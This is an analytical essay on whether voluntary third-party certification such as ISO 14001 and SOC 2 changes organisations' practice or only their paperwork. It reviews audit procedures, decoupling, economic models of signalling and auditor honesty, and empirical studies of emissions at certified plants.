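# Does voluntary third-party certification change practice or only paperwork?

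## What certification is and how a change in practice is told from paper compliance

Certification is a written statement by an outside body that an organisation, a product or a process meets a stated standard. Factories hold certificates for environmental management and worker safety, farms for how they grow coffee, and hospitals for patient care (usually called accreditation). Many are voluntary, which means the organisation asks for the audit, pays for it and may withdraw. Companies that build or use AI can now be certified, also voluntarily, under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems.

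Customers and neighbours of a certified factory usually see only the certificate. It is harder to find out whether people inside work differently because of it. The certificate looks the same whether an organisation changed its practice in order to pass, wrote the required documents and carried on as before, or already had good practices and applied because passing would take little effort.

### Who does what, and who pays

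A scheme is a standard together with its rules for auditing, certifying, publishing and expelling. The scheme owner writes those rules. The auditor checks an organisation, called the auditee, and issues the certificate. "Auditor" can mean either the certification company or the person it sends. There may also be an accreditation body, which approves and supervises auditors.

ISO 14001, a widely used standard for environmental management, shows how loosely the parts of a certification system can be connected. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, writes the standard but issues no certificates and doesn't let anyone use its logo to advertise them. Companies such as TÜV NORD and DNV do the auditing. National accreditation bodies check those companies, normally once a year according to DNV's *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification*,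 and can withdraw their approval. But accreditation is optional, so an auditor without it can still sell certificates, and ISO advises buyers that such an auditor is not necessarily disreputable.

The auditee pays the auditor, and the auditor pays the accreditation body. The people who rely on the certificate don't pay the auditor directly and have no say in choosing it. ISO/IEC 17021-1, ISO's rulebook for auditors, treats the auditee's payment as a potential threat to impartiality. The rules forbid the plainest conflicts of interest but still let the auditee be the auditor's customer. Under the guidance that ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditation body, wrote for its assessors, an auditor may not sell advice on management systems or certify a company whose internal audits it carried out in the previous two years. It may depend on a single large client for its income, provided it covers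 the danger in its own risk analysis. ACCREDIA also concedes that its assessors find it almost impossible to learn from an auditor's accounts what other services it sells to the companies it certifies.

### One cycle under ISO 14001

Suppose a paint factory wants an ISO 14001 certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the procedure, and IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an accreditation body, covers it clause by clause. The factory first applies, naming the sites and activities the certificate should cover and any consultant who helped it prepare. The auditor works out how long the audit should take, agrees the dates with the factory and sends it the names of the audit team, and the factory may object to them.

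The initial audit has two stages. Stage 1 is mainly a document review. The auditor reads the environmental policy and the system's other paperwork, checks that the factory has begun its own internal audits, and judges whether it is ready for Stage 2. Stage 2 takes place on site, where the auditor interviews staff, watches work and goes through records to check whether the factory has put the system into practice. The auditor records each failure to meet a requirement as a "nonconformity", with the evidence for it, but must not suggest its cause or a remedy, since that would be consultancy.

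The next step is corrective action, in which the factory has to analyse why each nonconformity arose and propose a remedy. TÜV NORD's *Description of the certification process* (2025) gives it six weeks from the last day of the audit. For a major nonconformity, the auditor needs to see the remedy in place before the factory can be certified; for a minor one, a plan is enough. The auditor may often verify a remedy from documents the factory sends, without going back. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

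The certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns at least once each calendar year for an on-site surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system. In the third year the auditor carries out a renewal audit, in which TÜV NORD checks every requirement again. If the factory refuses these visits or stops meeting the standard, the auditor must suspend the certificate, and then withdraw it or narrow its scope if nothing changes.

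### What a certificate is a certificate of

ISO 14001 is a standard for a management system. It covers how an organisation sets goals, assigns responsibility, checks its work and corrects mistakes. Unlike a standard for results, it sets no limit on, for example, the solvent vapour that a paint factory may release per tonne of paint. ISO's *Environmental management systems*, the final draft of the 2026 edition, states that adopting the standard "will not in itself guarantee optimal environmental outcomes", and that two organisations doing similar work can both conform with different performance goals. The standard requires continual improvement but doesn't specify how much, and a note allows for interruptions.

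ISO has promoted the new edition, published in April 2026, as a shift from measuring process to measuring performance. Its scope still contains no specific environmental performance criteria (ISO, 2026). Both statements can be true because "performance" in this system means progress towards goals that the organisation chose for itself. The certificate is still meant to show more than orderly paperwork. *Conformity assessment* (2015), ISO's rulebook for auditors, states that certification demonstrates that the system meets the requirements, works in practice and can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives. This is a claim about behaviour, which evidence can support or refute.

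Schemes also differ in who writes the rules. In an industry-run scheme, the companies that will be audited, or their trade association, control the standard. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began this way. In a multi-stakeholder scheme, other groups also vote. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies forests, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting weight. Outside votes make it harder for companies to write a standard they already meet, but they do not determine how closely auditors inspect the forests.

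The line between voluntary and compulsory certification is not sharp. ISO notes that law or contract requires certification in some industries, and a parts supplier whose main customer insists on a certificate has little choice even where no law requires one. The difference affects how well evidence from compulsory audits applies to voluntary schemes. When a law makes every plant in a region undergo an audit, the plants did not choose to take part, and a regulator can punish the bad ones. How managers respond to that threat may be a poor guide to how they would act under a scheme they are free to leave. Evidence on how auditors behave when the auditee chooses and pays them applies much better, because many compulsory audits share that arrangement with voluntary certification.

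### SOC 2 reports and audit depth

In computer security, customers most often ask for a SOC 2 report, which follows rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It is technically an accountant's opinion rather than a certificate, but it serves the same purpose. The company describes its system and the controls that protect it, and an independent accounting firm evaluates them against published criteria and reports the results. The criteria always cover security, and the company may add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy.

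A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on one stated date. For a Type II report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and list their tests and the exceptions they found. Only the Type II test can detect a company that has a rule but doesn't follow it consistently. If the rule is that the accounts of staff who leave must be closed within a day, the accountants doing a Type I report check on 30 June that the rule exists and that somebody has the means to carry it out. For Type II, they sample the people who left between January and June and compare each leaving date with the date the account closed.

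Audit depth here means how much an audit examines and how. It covers the scope, time, sample size, notice given, access granted, and whether the auditor tests practice or only reads documents. Two audits against the same standard can differ on all of these, and the certificate doesn't have to show it. An ISO 14001 audit is of middling depth because it goes beyond document review to include site visits and interviews, but has several limits. The auditor settles the scope after discussion with the company, may visit only some sites if the company does the same work at many, and normally goes around with a company guide. Each report must carry a disclaimer that the audit is based on sampling. Unannounced visits are possible, according to IAS, to follow up complaints, changes or a suspension, but they are not routine, so a factory can usually prepare for an audit, for example by putting its solvent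 store in order.

### Two ways for a rule to fail

A prepared visit can hide a gap between an organisation's official procedures and its daily work, which sociologists call decoupling. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures help the work. The expected rules often clash with the demands of daily work, so the organisation connects the two only loosely. Meyer and Rowan added that inspection threatens this arrangement, so organisations keep it rare or make it ceremonial, and that outsiders, including accrediting agencies, tend to take credentials at face value. They did not regard this as fraud, because people inside often work hard and in good faith to keep things running behind the official structure.

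Policy-practice decoupling means an organisation adopts a rule on paper but does not follow it in daily work. For example, a paint factory may require its shift leader to inspect the solvent store every week and sign a log, but nobody does the inspections, and on the evening before the audit someone fills in ten weeks of signatures.

In means-ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule, but the rule does not produce the intended result. Here the shift leader does inspect the store every week and logs it honestly, but emissions do not fall because nearly all of the vapour escapes from the drying ovens, which the inspection does not cover. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this form has become the more common and the more consequential one, because growing demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies require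 even where nobody can tell whether it helps. They expected such organisations to become more complex internally, to reform themselves continually and to divert resources from their core goals. They reviewed existing research and did not count cases, so "more common" is best read as a hypothesis. Meyer and Rowan had partly anticipated the idea in 1977, when they wrote that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients" and observed that hospitals try to ignore their cure rates.

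A deeper audit helps with only one of these failures. An auditor who talks to the night shift or arrives without warning may well discover the forged log. But the auditor of the honest log will correctly find that the factory conforms, however long the visit lasts. Someone has to measure the vapour to discover the problem with the ovens. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues similarly that scholars of corporate responsibility have to move from asking whether companies carry out their programmes to studying how those programmes affect the environment and society.

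### Who would have been cleaner anyway

Measuring vapour at certified factories is still not enough, because the factories that seek a certificate are not a random draw. Imagine that certified plants emit 80 units a year on average and uncertified plants 100. It is tempting to credit certification with the difference of 20. But suppose the certified plants already emitted 82 before they had the certificate, while the others stayed at 100 throughout. The calculation is then

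(80 − 82) − (100 − 100) = −2.

Of the 20-unit difference, 18 units existed before certification (a selection effect), and certification itself caused at most 2 (a treatment effect).

Attributing even the 2-unit drop to certification assumes that these plants would have stayed at 82 without the certificate, just as the others stayed at 100. If a new manager both replaced the old boiler and applied for the certificate, the boiler may account for the whole drop. The estimate can also be too low. A plant has to build its system before the auditor arrives, and stage 1 checks that it has done so. If the certified plants had emitted 88 two years earlier and came down to 82 while preparing, a researcher who uses the year before the certificate as the baseline will miss 6 units of real change. Uncertified plants may also have the same system, since ISO allows an organisation to adopt the whole of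 ISO 14001 and declare that it conforms. Comparing plants with and without certificates may then show the effect of the audit but little about the effect of the system.

### Measures that do not come from the auditor

All of this depends on a trustworthy emissions figure, so the source of the figure matters as much as the arithmetic. Audit scores, counts of nonconformities and the share of corrective actions closed all come from the auditor. If scores rise over three rounds of audits, the factory may have improved, learned what auditors look for, or found a more lenient auditor. Readers can't tell which from the scores alone, and an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to let them rise.

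Better measures come from sources independent of both the auditor and the audited company. Satellite images show whether trees are standing. Death registers and insurance claims record harm to people whether or not an auditor visited. In a back-check, a second team remeasures something the auditor has already reported on, which tests the auditor as well as the factory. The emissions that a company reports to a government register are only partly independent, because they come from the company rather than the auditor. A plant that starts to keep better records may report more pollution, or more injuries, in the same year that the true figure falls.

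## What theory predicts about who certifies and who changes

Economists have mostly asked why anyone should believe a certificate, while sociologists have mostly asked why organisations want one. Their answers lead to different predictions about which organisations apply and whether certification changes them.

### A certificate as a signal

The theory of signalling goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which workers know how productive they are and employers don't. In the standard version, as the economists Kurlat and Scheuer describe it, education is pure waste, but it is harder for less productive workers, so employers can treat a degree as evidence of productivity.

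The same reasoning applies to a certificate. It separates clean factories from dirty ones only if

cost of passing for a clean factory < what the certificate earns < cost of passing for a dirty factory.

Suppose a certificate brings a paint factory 300,000 in extra profit. A clean factory spends 100,000 on preparing for the audit. A dirty one would have to spend 500,000, because it would first need to replace its ventilation and retrain its shifts. Only the clean factory applies, so customers are right to trust the certificate. But if the auditor reads only documents, either factory can pay a consultant 100,000 for an equally good manual, so both apply. Customers can no longer use the certificate to distinguish clean factories from dirty ones, and once they realise this they stop paying extra for it.

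Making the certificate expensive doesn't solve this, because the condition depends on the difference in cost between clean and dirty plants. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, cite a range of $25,000 to over $100,000 per site for setting up and auditing an ISO 14001 system, and the plant managers they interviewed called the paperwork costs substantial. But paperwork probably costs a dirty plant about as much as a clean one.

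A signal can work without changing anyone's behaviour. In the standard signalling model, education does not make workers more productive, and the clean paint factory was already clean when it applied. If no factory changed its practice, the whole gap between certified and uncertified factories would be a selection effect. But a dirty factory would gain from certification if it could clean up and pass for less than 300,000. Signalling can therefore produce some real change, mostly among organisations that were already close to the standard.

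If certificates simply signalled good performance, the best performers should be the most eager to get them. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American plants under clean air rules, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. Plants that had broken the rules about half the time in 1995 and 1996 were the most likely to join, with a predicted probability of 1.8%, compared with about 1% for plants that always complied and for plants that never did. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the perfect compliers may already have had good reputations, while the worst may have expected the certificate to cost more than it was worth. The exact percentages deserve little weight because so few plants were certified, but the pattern fits poorly with the simple signalling theory.

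### Sharing a reputation

Potoski and Prakash treat a certification scheme as a club. Economists define a "club good" as something that many people can enjoy at once but that can be closed to outsiders, such as a golf course. Here the club good is the reputation attached to the logo. To share in it, members have to follow the standard, which costs them far more than any fee.

van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, turned this into a formal model. Customers can't see how a factory produces, so a factory acting alone can't charge more for clean production and never bothers with it. A club that monitors its members perfectly makes their claims credible. A factory then joins if the higher price covers both the extra cost of clean production and its share of the club's expenses. Here the certificate does cause a change in practice, because no member would have produced cleanly without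 it.

Much of that result depends on perfect monitoring. In a club of 200 members, one might save 2 million by skipping the required work. If the harm to the logo costs the club 4 million, spread evenly, that member loses only 20,000. Every other member faces the same temptation. In *Green Clubs*, a review of the research, Potoski and Prakash (2013) name outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions as three "swords" against shirking. Their earlier book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, sorts clubs by whether their standards and enforcement are strong or weak, and predicts that those with strong enforcement are the most likely to improve performance. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares the rules of more than 400 programmes, likewise concludes that weak monitoring lets members shirk even when the standard is strong.

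ISO 14001 is an odd case for the theory because it has outside audits but, according to Potoski and Prakash (2005), no mechanism for punishing members who fall short. Auditors can suspend a certificate, but that is a mild sanction if customers never hear about it.

Strict rules also deter some of the organisations with the most room to improve, and a scheme that attracts only those already performing well has little left to change. A lax scheme can attract many members quickly and still change nothing. Potoski and Prakash conclude that no single design suits every industry, which is sensible but makes the theory harder to refute. A firmer prediction is that, for a given standard and set of members, practice should improve more where monitoring and sanctions are stronger.

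### What the auditor has to gain

Economists have also modelled the auditor's interests separately. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that in a class of markets, an auditor with no competitors does best by announcing only whether quality is above some minimum. One reason is that a factory that barely passes will pay well for a certificate that puts it in the same group as the best factories, whereas a detailed report would expose it. Pass-or-fail certificates are common in practice. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers report quality, notes that Underwriters Laboratories and similar bodies typically keep their exact test results confidential.

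How much an auditor discloses affects behaviour because a factory gains nothing from exceeding the pass mark if nobody will hear about it. In *A monopolistic market for certification*, Albano and Lizzeri (1997) modelled producers who choose their quality and found that the amount of disclosure strongly influenced that choice. Lizzeri also showed that competition among auditors can lead them to reveal everything.

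All of that assumes the auditor tells the truth. Strausz (2004) examined when it would in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*. In each period of his model, a new producer brings one item to market. Its quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the producer knows it. Buyers pay what they believe the item is worth. An honest auditor spends c to measure the quality exactly and charges the producer a fee of p. Producers with quality above 2p buy the audit. The others sell uncertified at a price of p, the average quality in their group.

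The auditor can also sell a false certificate of perfect quality. A producer who would have received p now receives 1, so he will pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. Buyers discover the real quality after they use the item, and then never believe this auditor again. Strausz's condition for honesty can be rearranged as

λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c).

The left side is the value of the bribe to the auditor, where λ is 1 for cash and lower for less efficient favours. On the right side, (1 − 2p) is the share of producers who buy honest audits and (p − c) is the profit on each audit. The discount factor δ is what a unit of money due next period is worth today, and the fraction in brackets adds up all the future periods.

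If bribes are paid in cash, audits cost nothing and the fee is 0.25, the most profitable fee for an honest monopolist, then the bribe is 0.75 and honest work earns an average of 0.125 per period. Cheating once brings in as much as six periods of honesty, so the auditor refuses the bribe only if its discount factor δ is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. The required δ rises to about 0.95 if competition drives the fee down to 0.05, and to about 0.92 if the fee stays at 0.25 but a rival takes half the customers. Strausz therefore expects honest auditing to need high fees and to favour a single large auditor. This is in tension with Lizzeri's result, because competition may make honest auditors reveal more but also make it harder for them to stay honest.

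Patience is probably the easiest of these conditions to meet, since an auditor with new customers every week hardly discounts the value of the next one. The harder condition is that buyers learn the truth and leave for good after a single lie. Someone who buys a tin of paint will never find out whether the factory's solvent store was in order, so the auditor may lose no business by issuing a false ISO 14001 certificate.

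An auditor's incentive to stay honest also depends on whose future business is at stake. In Strausz's basic model, each producer appears once, so the auditor's later income comes from other producers who want a certificate from an auditor known to be honest. A real factory comes back every year and can take its fees elsewhere, so its own repeat business can serve as the bribe. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, similarly find that a company may prefer to win over regulators with the prospect of a lucrative job later than with a hidden payment. Stolper, who reviews models of certification, points to a growing number in which auditors do issue inflated certificates in equilibrium.

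The usual remedies aren't obviously right either. Strausz argued that the American ban on selling accounting and consulting together might weaken honesty, because it removes income that a disgraced auditor would lose. That seems doubtful where the client who wants a lenient audit also buys the advice, as allegedly happened with Enron and its auditor, Andersen. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) complicates the case for full disclosure, which raises what a producer will pay for a false result. An impatient auditor may therefore stay honest only if the published results are imprecise. Stahl and Strausz (2017) find that markets become more transparent when sellers pay for certification than when buyers do, partly because the decision to apply is informative. That advantage matters little if sellers can buy a favorable result, so an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed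 how auditors were chosen and paid is especially relevant.

### When it pays to change

A single inequality connects these models. An organisation that has joined a scheme, and cares only about money, changes its practice if

cost of complying < chance of detection × loss on exposure.

Suppose complying would cost an organisation 2 million, and being caught pretending to comply would cost it 10 million in lost orders. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected loss from pretending is 1 million, so the organisation changes only its paperwork. Above 20%, the expected loss exceeds the cost of complying (at 30% it is 3 million), so the organisation changes its practice.

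"Detection" here requires the auditor to look at the relevant part of the factory, recognise the fault and report it. If the auditor looks there 60% of the time, recognises the fault in half of those cases and always reports it, the chance of detection is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. If the same auditor reports only one in three of the faults it recognises, the chance falls to 10%, though the visit would look just as thorough. Audit depth affects the first two steps, the auditor's incentives affect reporting, and the scheme's sanctions and disclosure affect the size of the loss.

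Repeated audits make a factory more likely to be caught. Three independent audits with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance of catching it at least once, which would be enough if the 2 million were a one-off cost. The chance is lower if the auditor checks the same binder each year, because the audits are then not independent.

In a voluntary scheme the organisation can also stay out. Suppose it profits from pretending to comply when the chance of detection is 10%, and better audits raise that chance to 30%. If the certificate is worth 3 million, the organisation will start complying, which still leaves it 1 million ahead. If the certificate is worth only 1.5 million, it will leave, because complying would cost more than the certificate brings in. In that case, better audits shrink the scheme without changing practice. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash see a version of this problem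 in programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Because politics prevents the agency from offering companies much, Coglianese and Nash expect few companies to join any programme that asks much of them.

### Rules that begin on paper

Many organisations never make this calculation. On Meyer and Rowan's account, they may want a certificate for its legitimacy even when no customer pays extra for it, and policy-practice decoupling is then likely. But a rule adopted for show can later change practice. Prakash reported in earlier research that Baxter and Eli Lilly both hired extra staff to handle the paperwork and management demands of their ISO 14001 systems. Such staff may only maintain the records, but they also have a professional interest in whether the system works and may start asking why a weekly inspection never happens.

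Potoski and Prakash describe a sociological view of voluntary schemes, in which companies learn from each other and come to share a sense of proper conduct. The United Nations Global Compact, a corporate responsibility programme, was meant to work as such a learning network. They say that whether shared norms are enough to stop deliberate shirking is an empirical question. They also accept that a scheme set up to fend off regulation may grow into a serious one. Some organisations break rules because they don't know them or lack the skill to follow them, particularly small suppliers who joined a scheme because a customer insisted. Bigger penalties do little for these companies, but the routines a standard requires might help them a lot.

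### Observations that would tell the models apart

A study that tracked the same organisations from before they began preparing for certification would distinguish two of the models. Under pure signalling, the gap in practice between certified and uncertified organisations exists from the start and doesn't grow. Club theory implies that the gap appears as members adopt the standard, and that it becomes larger in schemes with stronger enforcement.

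Changing the chance of detection without changing the standard would help more, for example by sending auditors unannounced or paying them from a common fund. If factories then clean up, they had been weighing the risk of being caught. If auditors report more violations but a back-check finds the factories as dirty as before, the earlier reports understated the violations and the penalties are still too small. When results cluster just inside a limit, remeasuring them helps explain why. If the cluster remains, that suggests factories are doing just enough to pass, as Lizzeri's minimum standard would encourage. If it disappears, that suggests auditors were adjusting their figures to fall within the limit.

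The organisational account is easiest to test once a certificate lapses and the pressure to comply ends. People who have come to regard a rule as part of the job should keep following it, whereas a factory that complied only for fear of exposure should stop. A weekly inspection of the solvent store would be a better test than new ventilation, because somebody has to choose to repeat the inspection, while the ventilation stays in place whatever the managers think.

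## Studies comparing certified and uncertified companies

Many factories certified to ISO 14001 also report their pollution to a government register, so researchers can compare them with uncertified factories using figures that don't come from the auditor. Researchers have made such comparisons for more than twenty years without reaching agreement. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 earlier studies that used figures for pollution or energy use instead of managers' opinions. Eight found an improvement, six found no significant difference and two had mixed results.

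A count like this can mislead, because the studies differ greatly in size and in how seriously they deal with selection effects.

### Methods for a fairer comparison

Matching pairs each certified factory with an uncertified one that is similar in, for example, industry, size and past emissions. It can only account for differences that are in the data. If certified factories tend to have more conscientious managers, and nobody has measured conscientiousness, the effect of those managers will look like an effect of certification. Most studies of ISO 14001 instead use regression, which adjusts for the same kinds of differences with a formula and also can't account for unmeasured ones.

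Difference-in-differences, the calculation used earlier for the plants that went from 82 units to 80, compares changes in certified and uncertified companies instead of levels. This removes any fixed difference between the two groups, including a permanent difference in managers, but not a difference in how fast they would have improved without certification.

An instrumental variable is something that makes certification more likely but has no other connection with emissions. Potoski and Prakash mention that Ford required its suppliers to become certified. Suppose Ford's paint suppliers are 40 percentage points more likely to hold a certificate than similar paint makers that sell elsewhere, and emit 2 fewer units on average. If Ford's requirement affects emissions only through the certificates, each certificate accounts for a reduction of 2 / 0.4 = 5 units. The estimate is wrong if Ford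 also asks its suppliers for paint with less solvent.

### American factories and their toxic releases

The United States requires many factories to report their yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 plants regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. In their other 2005 paper, they looked at how much time each plant in a similar set spent in breach of government regulations. They concluded that certified plants, as a group, spent less time in breach than they would have without certification, even after allowing for their earlier compliance.

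Potoski and Prakash modelled which plants would join and used the result to correct the comparison for selection. This works only if the model describes the decision well, including the influence of unmeasured motives. That is a demanding assumption with only 151 certified plants in the data.

The compliance records have the advantage of coming from regulators rather than the plants. But regulators may know which plants are certified, and the nine whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed all saw the certificate as a sign of some commitment. An official in Wisconsin said that very few regulators would give a certified plant an automatic pass. Even slightly gentler treatment, though, would improve a plant's record without any change in its practices.

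Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits deter deliberate violations, while the management system catches those that come from ignorance of the rules, but they had no direct evidence for either mechanism. They also noted that other voluntary programmes had apparently struggled to improve their members' performance, citing King and Lenox's 2000 study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Responsible Care did not yet require third-party certification at that time, so its early record is better evidence about unaudited promises than about certificates.

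King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, reached a different result on ISO 14001 with a larger sample, 7,899 American facilities between 1995 and 2001. They weighted each facility's releases by toxicity and compared the total with the amount a statistical model predicted. Certification was not significantly associated with better performance. This fits their account of certification as a signal to trading partners who lack information about a company or fear being exploited. Factors the researchers couldn't measure may again have affected the result. If plants tended to certify when they expected trouble with their emissions, for example, the comparison could miss a real improvement.

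Russo (2009) followed 242 electronics plants from 1996 to 2001 and found that certified plants had lower toxic emissions, and that emissions were lower the longer a plant had operated under the standard. He also accounted for whether a plant had an environmental management system at all. The link between time and emissions could mean that such a system gradually changes how people work, or that the cleanest plants were the first to certify.

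Szymanski and Tiwari (2004) found that 75% of 264 certified American plants reduced their toxic emissions after adopting ISO 14001. This favourable result is much easier to discount because they had no uncertified plants for comparison, so they couldn't tell how many of the plants would have reduced their emissions anyway.

### Following companies for longer

Panel studies follow the same plants or companies over several years, so researchers can compare each one with its own past. Barla (2007) used monthly data from 37 pulp and paper plants in Quebec. Certified plants discharged less organic pollution, measured by the oxygen it uses up in water, but their discharges of suspended solids were no lower. With so few plants, new treatment works at one or two of them could have produced the difference.

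Jeong and Lee (2022) studied a much larger panel, of 2,690 South Korean plants from 2001 to 2014. Certification reduced air pollution, water pollution and solid waste relative to production. It also made plants less energy-efficient, because they used more pollution-control equipment, which consumed power. Similarly, if the paint factory installed a device to burn off solvent vapour, its air pollution would fall but its energy bill would rise. The extra equipment is some of the better evidence in this literature that certification led to physical changes.

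That conclusion depends heavily on the instruments. Jeong and Lee used the quality certificate ISO 9001 and how common ISO 14001 was in a plant's sector and region. Sam and Song (2022), who found lower carbon dioxide emissions among certified firms in a sample of 367 South Korean manufacturers, also used ISO 9001. Having one ISO certificate makes a second easier to get, as the method requires. But the method also requires that quality management have no effect of its own on pollution, which is doubtful, since a factory that spoils fewer batches of paint also wastes less solvent.

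Two studies of large international companies, both of which included quality certification alongside ISO 14001, give more reason to doubt the Korean instrument. In *Greener standards, cleaner production?*, companies with more quality-certified sites had higher greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy. In *The impact of ISO 14001 on firm environmental and economic performance* (Arocena, Orcos and Zouaghi, 2021), a quality certificate was associated with lower carbon emissions per unit of revenue. The outcomes are different, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but either link would undermine the instrument.

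Arocena and colleagues studied 583 listed companies in 46 countries from 2009 to 2018, recording the percentage of each company's sites that held the certificate. Companies with a higher percentage emitted less carbon per unit of revenue, and the difference was greater in countries with weaker environmental records. Arocena and colleagues think companies in stricter countries had less left to improve.

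Arocena and colleagues then checked for selection with a model that first estimates which companies would certify. The model's correction term was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they concluded that selection was not a serious problem. But in the same regression, more certification goes with higher carbon intensity (a coefficient of 0.169 with a standard error of 0.069). They dismiss the regression's estimates as unreliable for other reasons, which makes it weak evidence that selection was not a problem. The paper also reports 6,733 yearly observations, although ten years of data on 583 companies can supply at most 5,830.

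The 2025 study covers 512 large companies outside the service sector from 2013 to 2022. On average, they had certificates at 51% of their sites. The study models a company's energy use per unit of output as depending on the previous year's figure and the share of its sites that are certified. It uses each company's own earlier figures as instruments, rather than an outside event, such as Ford's demand, that would push some companies into certification for reasons unrelated to their energy use.

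According to this model, certifying all of a company's sites, rather than none, is associated with an immediate fall of about 16% in energy used per unit of output. Greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy fall by about 13%, and the share of renewable energy rises by 5.5 percentage points. Emissions per unit of non-renewable energy do not change significantly, so the companies seem to have switched some of their energy supply to renewables without making their fossil fuel use any cleaner.

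The long-run estimates are much harder to believe. Energy use changes slowly, and the model puts the carry-over from one year to the next at 0.966. The paper calculates the eventual effect by dividing the immediate one by whatever does not carry over:

−0.179 / (1 − 0.966) ≈ −5.26.

These figures are logarithms, so a company that certified all of its sites would eventually use e^(−5.26), or about 0.5%, of the energy per unit of output that it used before. A management system can't save a steelmaker 99% of its energy. The paper expresses the result as a fall of 5.26% for each extra percentage point of sites, which makes it look less extreme. The result is unreliable because dividing by 0.034 greatly magnifies any error in the carry-over. A simpler version of the model in the same paper has a carry-over of 0.285 and an immediate effect of −0.122, which implies an eventual saving of about 16%.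 That version is known to understate the carry-over, so the true saving may be larger, but the model's estimates are too imprecise to show how much larger.

A standard comparison of each company with its own past, which does not adjust for the previous year's energy use, puts the saving at about 2%. The margin of error runs from a 15% saving to a 13% increase. The 2025 paper reasonably argues that such static comparisons are biased because they ignore how slowly energy use changes. But it describes its own findings as associations, not proof of cause, so it is surprising that it concludes the companies did not adopt ISO 14001 merely as a gesture. Companies that care about energy may both save more of it and certify more sites.

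### Differences among certified companies

An average can hide a difference between companies that use their management system and companies that only keep its paperwork up to date. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of standard implementation from certification*, examined toxic emissions at 72 American facilities and found no significant difference between certified and uncertified facilities. They also looked at how well the certified facilities had implemented the standard. According to Ferrón Vílchez (2017), in *The dark side of ISO 14001*, the certified facilities that spent little time or money on maintaining their systems had results no different from those of uncertified facilities.

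Policy-practice decoupling would produce this pattern. But a sample of 72 is small, and dividing it by quality of implementation makes each group smaller still. A prosperous plant may also be able to afford both a well-kept system and cleaner equipment, in which case the comparison would attribute the equipment's effect to the system.

Most other research on implementation relies on what managers say about their own plants. Yin and Schmeidler (2009) surveyed all holders of the ISO 14001 certificate in the United States. Facilities that had built the standard into their daily operations were more likely to report environmental improvement and to say that certification had contributed to it. The same was true of facilities that had added measurable performance goals, which the standard leaves to their discretion. The survey did not include uncertified facilities. It also relied on the same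 people to report both the effort and the result, and managers who have worked on a system for years may be inclined to believe it is effective.

Ferrón-Vílchez (2016), in *Does Symbolism Benefit Environmental and Business Performance*, compared certified and uncertified facilities using 1,214 responses from seven countries to a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Only certified facilities that monitored many kinds of environmental impact reported real improvement. On its face, this suggests that certification helps companies that are serious about it. Her 2017 paper, which uses 1,961 facilities from the same survey, finds that facilities whose environmental practices brought little improvement were more likely to be certified. Both results can be true if some certified facilities take certification seriously and others do not. The papers do not independently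 confirm each other because they share a survey. Only about a quarter of the facilities that received the questionnaire answered it.

Wagner (2020), in *Global governance in new public environmental management*, asked whether certified manufacturers go on to do things the standard doesn't require. He used surveys of European companies between 2001 and 2016, with 832 observations from Germany and 1,492 from other countries. The effects of certification were limited, particularly on preventing pollution at its source and on reducing the impact of products after they leave the factory. This result is somewhat more persuasive than those of the favourable surveys, because managers have more reason to overstate their environmental activities than to understate them.

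### Why the results differ

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Result for certified plants or companies | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potoski and Prakash, on emissions | More than 3,000 US plants | Change in reported toxic emissions | Larger reductions | The model of who joins has to be right |
| Potoski and Prakash, on compliance | About 3,700 US plants | Time in breach of regulations | Better compliance | Regulators may treat certified plants more gently |
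| King and colleagues | 7,899 US plants | Toxic releases compared with prediction | No significant relationship | Unmeasured reasons for certifying |
| Russo | 242 US electronics plants | Toxic emissions | Lower, and lower with time | Cleaner plants may have certified first |
| Aravind and Christmann | 72 US plants | Toxic emissions | No significant difference | Very small sample |
| Jeong and Lee | 2,690 South Korean plants | Pollution and energy efficiency | Less pollution, worse efficiency | Quality certificates may affect pollution directly |
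| Arocena and colleagues | 583 listed companies | Carbon per unit of revenue | Lower | The selection check has the opposite sign |
| *Greener standards, cleaner production?* | 512 large companies | Energy per unit of output | About 16% lower at once | The result depends on the choice of model |
| Yin and Schmeidler | US certificate holders | Managers' reports | More improvement where daily work changed | No uncertified plants, and self-reports |
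| Ferrón-Vílchez | 1,214 plants in seven countries | Managers' reports | Improvement only with broad monitoring | Self-reports |

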